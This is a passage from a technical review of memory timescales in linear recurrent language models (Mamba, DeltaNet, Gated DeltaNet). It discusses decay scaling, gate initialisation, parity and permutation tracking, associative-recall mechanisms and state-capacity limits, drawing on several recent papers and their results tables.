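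These factors multiply the decay rate, so they also shorten every time constant to a half or a third of its original value. Scaling A still kept the long-context perplexity of a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters from exploding, even though it made the model forget faster. Nearby text is usually enough to predict the next token fairly well, so low perplexity at 128K tokens mainly shows that the model hasn't broken down. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model remembers the start of the text.

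Lu and colleagues then calibrated one factor per layer, using 20 samples of the length they wanted to test. They followed MambaExtend's procedure but applied the factors to A. The table gives some of their perplexities on PG19.

| Method | Mamba 1.4B, 2K | Mamba 1.4B, 64K | Mamba-2 1.3B, 2K | Mamba-2 1.3B, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 9.7 | 444 | 9.5 | 1,479 |
| DeciMamba | 11.5 | 28.5 | not tested | not tested |
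| LongMamba | not tested | not tested | 10.1 | 13.6 |
| Constant factor on A | 44.7 | 114 | 11.1 | 13.2 |
| Calibrated factors on Δ (MambaExtend) | 4.7 | 1,648 | 4.3 | 27.5 |
| Calibrated factors on A | 5.3 | 19.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The calibrated results look too good at 2K, where the unmodified models already work well. Correcting the decay with 48 scaling factors could not plausibly halve the perplexity there. The calibration or the scoring probably differed in a way that makes these rows incomparable with the others.

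Across three models and six input lengths, calibrated scaling of Δ gave lower perplexity than calibrated scaling of A in 11 of the 18 cases, higher perplexity in six, and the same in one. Scaling A gave lower perplexity at 64K in all three models, so its advantage is that it avoids the worst failures on very long inputs.

It is somewhat unclear whether the calibrated factors multiply A or log(A). According to the paper's text, they multiply A, but its plots label the quantity as log(A), which is the number Mamba's code stores. Multiplying log(A) by 0.5 would change rates of 4 and 0.25 to 2 and 0.5, moving both towards one. This would match the stated aim of shrinking large eigenvalues while enlarging small ones, whereas a single factor on A moves every eigenvalue in the same direction. If the factors did multiply log(A), they changed the ratios between timescales, which scaling Δ can't do.

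Passkey retrieval is a more direct test of memory, because the answer appears only once. Lu and colleagues trained only the scaling factors, one per channel in Mamba and one per head in Mamba-2, on passkey examples of 4,096 tokens. Scaling Δ worked slightly better in the smaller Mamba models and scaling A in the larger ones. In Mamba-2, scaling A was better almost everywhere and matched fine-tuning the whole model. Adjusting the decay parameters is enough to improve retrieval, but the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement comes from longer retention or a change in state size, because no condition altered the writes alone.

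### Strong decay favours memorised answers

Changing the decay before training avoids part of this problem because the other weights can adapt to the new state size. But it tests a different claim, that decay affects what a model learns to do.

Tong, Lotfi and colleagues study this in *On the Importance of Gating* (preprint, September 2026), using a task that has two solutions. Each of P items has a fixed label, +1 or −1. Every example shows the model some labelled items and then repeats one of them, and the model must give the label that item had in that example. With probability ε, the example shows the reverse of the fixed label. A model that memorises the fixed labels is right with probability 1 − ε, so only a model that reads the label from the context can be right every time.

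The researchers analyse a single decaying recurrence with a trainable readout. Let α be the share of the relevant item that survives until the question. At the start of training, the contribution of retrieval grows faster than that of memorisation by the ratio

Pα² / [(1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²]

P appears because every example trains the weight that reads labels from the context, whereas only one example in P trains the model's memory of a particular item. When α is small, retrieval grows faster if α exceeds

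α* ≈ √((1 − 2ε)/P)

With P = 32 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.16. An item four tokens before the question meets this threshold if the time constant is above 2.2 tokens, but an item 100 tokens before the question needs a time constant above 54 tokens. Tong and colleagues trained this simple model with the same P and ε, and the threshold correctly separated the runs where retrieval led early in training from the runs where memorisation led.

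A model below the threshold can still learn to retrieve, but slowly. For small α, the learning time grows as 1/(α ln(1/α)). Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this time by about 5, and lowering it further to 0.0001 multiplies it by about another 50. Since α = exp(−k/τ) for an item k tokens back, the learning time grows almost exponentially with distance.

Tong and colleagues found the same pattern in a full 24-layer Mamba-2. Each example listed up to 512 key–value pairs, mostly the same from one example to the next, and asked for values from the first tenth of the list. Memorising the usual values gives 43% accuracy. The model was still memorising after 100,000 training steps with Mamba-2's default decay rates. It learned to retrieve values from the list when the initial decay was weaker, and the weaker the decay, the sooner it learned.

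### Long inputs need some decay

Weak decay has a cost, because irrelevant items also stay in the state. In a second analysis, the labels are random, so memorisation is useless. If nothing decays, an item competes with the ℓ − 1 others in the context, and the error rate is approximately

Φ(−√(d/(ℓ − 1)))

where d is the number of dimensions in each item's vector and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 128 and 1,024 items, the model is wrong 36% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

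Decay reduces the number of competing items, but it also weakens old ones. Tong and colleagues show that when τ is much smaller than d, a model can retrieve items only up to a distance of order τ log(d/τ). The table applies the exact expression from their proof to a very long context, with d = 128 and an error rate of at most 10%.

| Time constant τ (tokens) | Farthest retrievable item (tokens back) |
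|---|---|
| 4 | 7 |
| 16 | 18 |
| 64 | 29 |
| 128 | 13 |
| 256 | none |

A slower eigenvalue has a longer time constant, but beyond a certain point, lengthening the time constant shortens the model's usable memory. White and colleagues found the same effect with random noise in the state. Here, the other stored items act as the noise.

As expected, when the questions were about the last pairs in the list, the 24-layer models that started with stronger decay did better on lists longer than any in training.

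### How far the gates move

The starting decay can have a lasting effect only if training doesn't undo it. Tong and colleagues tracked this in a task where the model had to choose the right logical rule from a list. The table gives the median time constant across heads in five of their seven settings.

| At the start (tokens) | After 200,000 training steps (tokens) |
|---|---|
| 21,000 | 12,000 |
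| 297 | 315 |
| 17 | 14 |
| 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 |

The largest change is less than a factor of two, while the starting values span five orders of magnitude. Individual heads may have changed more than the medians did. Even so, a trained gated model's timescales can largely reflect its initialisation, much as in fixed recurrences.

Feng and colleagues provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In a Gated DeltaNet with the usual random initialisation, the logarithms of the learned decay rates correlated at 0.93 with their starting values. But a shift shared by all heads would not lower this correlation, which would be exactly one if training halved every rate.

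### Weaker decay in a tool-calling model

Tong and colleagues also altered the gates of a pretrained language model, a Mamba-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. They multiplied its decay rates by a constant, then fine-tuned it to call software tools. In the benchmark they used, the model reads a list of tools, then a request, and must write a correct call. They put the most relevant tools first, farthest from the request. They trained the model on lists of up to 24 tools and tested it on longer ones as well.

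Models with weaker decay were moderately more accurate. They also made fewer calls to tools that weren't on the list, a sign that they relied more on the context and less on memorised names. Some did better than the model with its original decay rates, so the rates learned in pretraining weren't the best ones for this task.

This is the most realistic of the interventions, and it initially leaves the step sizes and writes unchanged. But fine-tuning then changed the other weights, so the result concerns what the model learned under weaker decay, not whether the same trained model would retain more if its decay were slowed. Contrary to the theory, decay had no visible effect on how well the models handled longer lists in the main test. But in a supplementary test with noisier tool rankings, models with weak decay lost accuracy as the lists grew.

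### Assigning a timescale to each head

The DAMI method of Feng and colleagues (October 2026) initializes heads with different memory timescales. The six heads in each layer of a Gated DeltaNet start with time constants of 4,096, 776, 147, 28, 5.3 and 1 tokens. DAMI also sets how strongly each head's step size responds to the current token, which Feng and colleagues call its sensitivity. They set it low in the first and last layers and high in the middle ones. For each head, they first choose the softplus bias that gives the desired sensitivity, then calibrate the decay rate.

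They trained models of about 100 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, in sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. They then tested whether the models could retrieve facts hidden in texts of 1K to 8K tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent for five gated architectures. The middle column shows a control with geometrically spaced decay rates but without DAMI's sensitivity settings.

| Architecture | Usual initialisation | Geometric rates only | DAMI |
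|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 30.4 | 33.5 | 44.4 |
| KDA | 26.4 | 33.7 | 43.1 |
| GDN2 | 30.3 | 33.5 | 43.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 10.0 | 13.7 | 24.4 |
| RWKV-7 | 23.9 | 20.7 | 29.2 |

The gains appear in every architecture. In Gated DeltaNet, they extend to the more distant facts at 1K, 2K and 4K, as expected if the slow heads were useful. The models didn't improve consistently on six real-world retrieval tasks, where average scores stayed below 7%.

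The ablations show that timescales alone don't produce the gain. When Feng and colleagues changed the sensitivity profile but aimed for the same time constants, Gated DeltaNet's average fell from 44.4% to between 24.3% and 33.3%. A time constant based on average decay can't distinguish a head whose state fades steadily from one that resets its state.

Another ablation casts some doubt on the size of the effect. Reducing the longest time constant from 4,096 to 2,048 tokens lowered the average by 15.3 points, to slightly below that of the usual initialisation. Failing every test at 4K and 8K would have lowered it by only 10.6 points, so at least 4.7 points of the drop must come from shorter texts. Yet the change only lowers the slowest head's retention over 1,000 tokens from 78% to 61%. Each condition has only one trained model, so chance differences between training runs may account for some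 of the drop.

Gated DeltaNet would still suit a cleaner experiment, because its write strength β doesn't depend on its decay factor and the block normalises what it reads from the state, which removes overall changes in size. One could scale the decay rates of a trained model, change nothing else, and measure retrieval at each distance. If uniform decay limits the model's memory, halving the rates should roughly double the distance at which accuracy falls off, at least until interference from other stored items becomes the limit.

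## How much of a model's task behaviour do its timescales explain?

A timescale measures how long a trace of an input lasts in the state. To answer correctly, a model also needs the trace to encode the right information and later computation to use it. Eigenvalue magnitudes directly describe only how long the trace lasts, so two models with the same timescales can behave very differently on a task.

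### Parity and the latch

Parity is the task of deciding whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A single number can solve it, starting at 1 and following

h_t = λ_t h_(t-1), with λ_t = 1 − 2x_t

A zero leaves the state unchanged, and a one flips its sign. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the states are −1, −1, 1 and −1. The final −1 means that the input has an odd number of ones.

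A latch stores one value and keeps it, so its eigenvalue λ is 1 at every step. A recurrence that computes something from the whole sequence can also have eigenvalues of magnitude one at every token. Both then have an infinite time constant and a Lyapunov exponent of zero, so no measure based on magnitudes can distinguish them.

In the parity recurrence, changing any earlier bit flips the current state, no matter how long ago that bit came. But if the bits are fair coin flips, the state is independent of each single bit. A probe for the bit from ten steps ago would therefore do no better than chance, and the memory function M(k) is zero at every lag.

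### Why positive eigenvalues fail at parity

Mamba and DeltaNet can't implement the sign flip, because the eigenvalues of their transitions always lie between zero and one. Stacking such layers doesn't help. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove that a linear recurrent network with finite precision and a fixed number of layers can compute parity for inputs of every length only if some layer has a transition with a negative or complex eigenvalue. They credit Sarrof et al. (2024) with the proof for diagonal transitions and extend it to all others.

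The proof uses an input of all ones, so the first layer applies the same transition at every step. With λ = 0.9 and a write of 1 per token, the state goes 1, 1.9, 2.71 towards 10, and at finite precision it eventually stops changing. The correct answer keeps alternating, so no readout can compute it from a constant state. The next layer then receives a constant input, and the same argument applies there.

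With an eigenvalue of exactly one, the state could count the ones and the readout could check whether the count is odd, but the count needs more bits as the sequence grows. In bfloat16 the count stops at 256, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it back down. The readout would also have to learn a function that switches between two values from each integer to the next, which Grazzi and colleagues consider hard to train.

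Negative real eigenvalues suffice for parity but not for counting modulo three. On an input of ones, a layer with real eigenvalues eventually settles or alternates between two values, while a count modulo three must cycle through three. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number other than a power of two requires some product of transition matrices to have a complex eigenvalue. For modulo three, the simplest example is a rotation by 120 degrees per token.

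DeltaNet's transitions can produce a sign flip over several tokens, as in the earlier example of three keys whose product has an eigenvalue of −1/8. But Grazzi and colleagues show that every eigenvalue of such a product is either exactly one or smaller than one in magnitude, so the flip always loses some of the stored content. With 30 keys spread evenly over half a turn, the state keeps 85% of its size per flip, whereas parity requires a lossless flip in a single token.

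### Extending the range to negative values

Grazzi and colleagues fix this by extending the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. In Mamba they replace each decay factor s with 2s − 1, and in DeltaNet they double β_t. Neither change adds computation. The recurrence stays stable because no transition can increase the state's norm.

In Mamba the change also gives the step size a new meaning:

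| Original factor s | Original time constant (tokens) | New eigenvalue 2s − 1 | New time constant (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 0.98 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | −0.98 | 49.5 |

With the new eigenvalue, a large Δ flips the state instead of erasing it, and a moderate Δ erases it. Anyone reading timescales from such a model has to compute them from that eigenvalue.

Grazzi and colleagues trained models on parity and on modular arithmetic with and without brackets. The training sequences had 3 to 40 tokens, and the test sequences had 40 to 256. The table gives accuracy for the best of three runs, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

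| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Mamba, [0, 1] | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Mamba, [−1, 1] | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| DeltaNet, [0, 1] | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| DeltaNet, [−1, 1] | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.26 |

Both models rose from chance accuracy to a perfect score on parity. The second column also fits the theory. Mamba's transitions are diagonal and real, so their products never have complex eigenvalues. DeltaNet's new transitions include reflections, and the product of two reflections is a rotation, which can have complex eigenvalues.

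The change mattered much less in language modelling. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters and Mamba with 370 million on 100 billion tokens of web text. With the wider range, validation perplexity was slightly worse, although DeltaNet's perplexity improved on code and mathematics, where they had expected state tracking to help. The average score on standard benchmarks fell from 46.1 to 45.8 for the smaller DeltaNet and rose from 47.3 to 48.2 for Mamba. A model that cannot solve parity can therefore predict ordinary text about as well as one that can.

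### Tracking permutations

State tracking means working out the state of a system from a sequence of updates. Parity is an easy case. A harder one is following five balls through a series of swaps to find where each ends up. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show that tracking chess moves contains the five-ball problem when the notation gives only the starting and target squares. They argue that evaluating code and following characters through a story contain it too.

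Merrill and colleagues prove that S4 and Mamba, like Transformers, can solve only problems in TC⁰ if their number of layers is fixed. TC⁰ is the class of problems solved by circuits of constant depth, built from gates that can count how many of their inputs are on. Composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. These models therefore can't solve it at every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, which most complexity theorists doubt.

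Parity lies in TC⁰, so this theorem doesn't rule it out. The apparent conflict with Grazzi and colleagues comes from different assumptions about precision. Merrill and colleagues let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the sequence length, which is just enough to keep an exact count of the ones.

The theorem covers any layer whose transition is either fixed or diagonal, whatever its eigenvalues, so slower decay can't remove the limit. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, S4, Mamba's recurrence and Transformers all failed to learn permutation composition with a fixed number of layers. A simple one-layer nonlinear recurrent network learned it, as did a single linear layer with a full transition matrix that depends on the input.

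DeltaNet's transition matrix isn't diagonal, and with the wider eigenvalue range it can swap two entries of the state in one step. For example, in a state with two entries, the key (1, −1)/√2 with a doubled β of 2 gives the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose eigenvalues are 1 and −1. When Grazzi and colleagues limited the updates to single swaps, one layer of the modified DeltaNet learned to track all 120 arrangements of five objects, while five layers of the original generalised only slightly beyond the training length. When the updates could be any permutation, every model failed before length 30. Spreading each permutation over four tokens let a five-layer modified DeltaNet continue to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. All the swap matrices have eigenvalues of magnitude one, so the time constants are the same for all 120 arrangements.

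Mamba-3, a newer architecture, uses rotations that depend on the input. Rotating by 180 degrees at each 1 in the input solves parity, and rotating by 120 degrees counts modulo three. Composing permutations requires keeping track of order, but these rotations commute, so their product is the same whatever the order of the tokens. They are also diagonal in complex coordinates, so Merrill and colleagues' limit probably still applies. *Beyond State Capacity*, an October 2026 preprint, notes that only small research versions of Mamba-3 are available, so the practical value of its rotations at larger scales is untested.

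*M²RNN* (2026) uses a nonlinear recurrence with a matrix as its state, citing the same limit on permutations as a reason. It therefore loses the simple parallel computation of linear recurrences and the exact link between eigenvalues and memory.

### Different spectra for the same task

A task can constrain the eigenvalues of a nonlinear network only loosely. In *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, Jarne (2020) trained networks of 50 tanh units on four tasks, each with two inputs that carry brief, noisy pulses. Three tasks required the network to output the logical AND, OR or XOR of the pulses. The fourth was a flip-flop, in which a pulse on one input switches the output on and a pulse on the other switches it off. Jarne trained more than 20 networks for each combination of task and initialisation scheme, using two such schemes,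 and found that networks with different eigenvalue distributions solved the same task.

Some of these networks had eigenvalues outside the unit circle. The corresponding modes would grow without limit in a linear recurrence, but the tanh in Jarne's networks stops the growth, and the activity settles at a fixed value or oscillates.

For example, a single unit with the recurrence h_t = tanh(1.5 h_(t-1)) has two stable states, at about 0.86 and −0.86, so it can store one bit indefinitely. The weight of 1.5 has no meaningful time constant. Linearising around either stable state gives an eigenvalue of 0.39, which corresponds to a time constant of about one step. This correctly describes how fast a small disturbance decays, but not how long the unit stores the bit, which persists because such disturbances decay.

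S4 and Mamba lack this mechanism, so Jarne's result doesn't transfer to them directly. Fixed linear layers can still produce the same behaviour with different spectra, as S4's starting matrix and its normal part do. The task-dependent spectra that Rickenbach and colleagues measured therefore don't rule out others that would have worked equally well.

### How Mamba links a key to its value

In associative recall, a model must link the two items in a pair, such as C and 3, before it can remember the pair. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) examines where in the network this linking happens.

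They trained small two-layer models on inputs with 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They then replaced the relevant key with a different token, which removes the information needed for the answer. Next, they restored one token's original activations at the input of the second layer and checked whether the correct answer returned. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for the widest models.

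| Model | Original input | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In the attention model, the first layer records the key at the position of its value, and the second layer looks it up. This two-step mechanism is called induction. Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, also uses induction. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the answer reaches the query by the end of the first layer, so a single layer both links the key to its value and retrieves the value.

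Arora and colleagues then shortened the convolution in Mamba's first layer. Recall stayed largely intact when they cut it from four tokens to two, but the model failed with a length of one or no convolution. They also restored the convolution's output at individual tokens, and found that in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the convolution carried the key to the token just after the value. The recurrence then only had to retrieve the pair. This supports the earlier explanation of why a convolution rescued Rickenbach and colleagues' one-layer models on a similar task.

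A filter that reaches back at most three tokens thus determines whether Mamba can recall pairs from much farther back. Two models with the same decay rates could score 90% and almost zero, depending on this filter. A short filter isn't sufficient, though, since Hyena, an architecture based on long convolutions, also has one and reached only 29.9%.

The result also depends on the task. In a second test, Arora and colleagues generated sequences from a random grammar, so that the two related tokens could be several positions apart. Mamba learned this task without its short convolution and reached 93.4%, slightly above Based at 92.2%. The interventions showed that it had switched to the two-layer mechanism, in which the recurrence of one layer linked the two tokens. The scores overstate retrieval somewhat, because some pairs are more common than others and the models could guess well even after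 the key was replaced.

Neither accuracy alone nor a retention curve would have revealed these differences. A retention curve shows only how much of the state persists, not whether the key and value were joined when they entered it.

### Capacity without decay

Even a model that links every pair correctly and never forgets can run out of room. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, a September 2026 preprint, analyse a simplified Mamba layer whose transition is the identity, so every time constant is infinite. After N_f pairs, its state is

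H = v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ + … + v_(N_f) k_(N_f)ᵀ

To recall a value, the layer multiplies H by the query q. The matching pair contributes its value at full strength, and every other pair contributes its value multiplied by k_nᵀq. If all the keys are at right angles to each other, those extra terms vanish. But N dimensions allow only N such directions, so with a vocabulary of thousands, the keys must overlap slightly and the extra terms add up to noise.

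Koren and colleagues derive the resulting probability of correct recall:

p ≈ Φ(√(ND/(N_f + N)) − √(2 ln V))

N is the state size, D is the width of the token vectors, V is the vocabulary size and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first root is the signal-to-noise ratio. The second is roughly the largest of V random noise values, which the signal has to exceed for the correct token to score highest. The next table applies the formula to a layer with D = 64 and V = 1,024.

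| Pairs in the context | Predicted recall, N = 64 | Predicted recall, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 97% | 99.8% |
| 128 | 81% | 97% |
| 256 | 44% | 81% |
| 1,024 | 4% | 15% |

Nothing decays in these cases, so the failures come entirely from the number of pairs. Doubling the state size helps about as much as halving the number of pairs, and no change to the eigenvalues would let the state hold more of them.

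The limit doesn't depend on how the pairs are stored. If each value is one of 512 tokens, identifying it takes 9 bits, so 256 independent values need 2,304 bits. A state with fewer bits can't hold them all, however it evolves. Koren and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for any recurrent model with a fixed-size state. For Mamba, the bound requires ND to grow in proportion to N_f ln V, and their circuit achieves this up to a constant factor.

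Experiments with trained models support the formula. Across a grid of N and D values, the accuracies of linear models were close to the predicted curve. Full Mamba layers did somewhat better than the formula predicts, but followed the same curve after one fitted adjustment. The grids show the best of several training runs, so they describe how much a layer can store rather than how much it usually stores after training. Removing a two-token convolution again caused complete failure. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall fell as the number of facts rose, and the model with the largest state recalled the most.

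Limited capacity and decay can both make a model fail on longer inputs, which usually contain more facts as well as more steps. To separate the two, one can add filler between a fixed set of facts and the question, which increases the decay, or replace filler with facts at a constant length, which increases the number of facts the state must hold. The separation is only approximate in a gated model, because its step sizes differ between filler and facts and it also writes some filler to the state.

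### Gates that act before relevance is known

Capacity shouldn't matter when the question comes first, because the model then needs to keep only one item. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz) tests this with prompts that name a person, list the entries of a synthetic phonebook and then ask for that person's number. It uses two pretrained Mamba-2 models, with about 8 and 7.3 billion parameters. The phonebooks typically had 150 entries for one model and 400 for the other. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew.

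Placing the word "target" before the relevant entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks. The extra word changes the distance between the entry and the question by at most two tokens, so decay over that distance can't explain the difference.

To find the cause, the researchers recorded the step sizes at the target number's ten digits in the marked prompt and inserted them into a run on the unmarked prompt, which raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked prompt. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the marked prompt to the level of the unmarked one. Multiplying the step sizes at those digits by a large constant gave nearly perfect recall, and shrinking them gave almost none.

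A larger step size strengthens the write and, if anything, shortens memory. Suppose a mode with a = −0.1 has Δ = 0.05 at each digit, and we raise Δ to 0.2. The share of the first digit that survives the other nine falls from 96% to 84%. But Mamba writes the digit four times as strongly, so the state holds about 3.5 times as much of it when the entry ends. Within that layer, the retention product over the rest of the phonebook stays the same. Based on the timescale, we would expect a slight loss, but the intervention produced a large gain.

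The researchers also traced why the model sets these step sizes poorly. They trained probes on the token's representation at each layer to tell the target entry from the others. With the marker, the probes could do this after one or two layers. Without it, they needed nearly ten layers to reach their best accuracy, and the step sizes began to reflect the distinction several layers after that. Correcting the step sizes helped most in the early and middle layers. In some of these layers, the representation already distinguished the target, but the step sizes didn't yet depend on that information.

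A probe can thus find information that the model fails to act on. The replacement experiments show more, because the researchers changed one quantity and observed the model's answer. The earlier passkey experiments switched off a whole layer's state, which showed that certain layers were necessary but did not separate writing from retention. In the tests with enlarged step sizes, the researchers still had to know which tokens mattered, so these tests show that Mamba's gates could solve the task, but not that a model could learn to set them.

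### When a timescale predicts failure

The timescale is informative for tasks that require little more than retaining information over a known delay. In the flip-flop task, a model must report the last value it was told to store and ignore everything since. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) shows that state-space models can solve this task easily, although it is a known weakness of Transformers. A positive eigenvalue near one is enough, because the state only has to stay the same.

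Suppose a flip-flop model stores the value as 1 or −1 in a mode with a = −1, and its step size on tokens it should ignore is 0.01. The stored value then decays with a time constant of 100 tokens. If other activity in the layer disturbs the readout by about 0.01, the sign becomes unreliable after roughly 460 ignored tokens, when the value has decayed to about the same size. Halving the step size should delay this to about 920 tokens.

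Tong and colleagues tested a prediction of this type on a small trained model. They expected the farthest retrievable item to lie at a distance of order τ log(d/τ), and this agreed well with the measured accuracy. Their model could carry an item forward only in its state, which decayed at the same rate at every token.

Larger models rarely meet those conditions. Predicting failure at a distance of 1,000 tokens requires the retention products over real text for every recurrent layer, including chains of layers that relay information in stages. If the slowest route has a time constant of 50 tokens, about two billionths of the input remains after 1,000 tokens. If the state also holds recent content of size one, this remainder is smaller than float32's rounding error, and no readout can recover it. A hybrid model could still answer correctly if one of its attention layers can attend to the original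 token.
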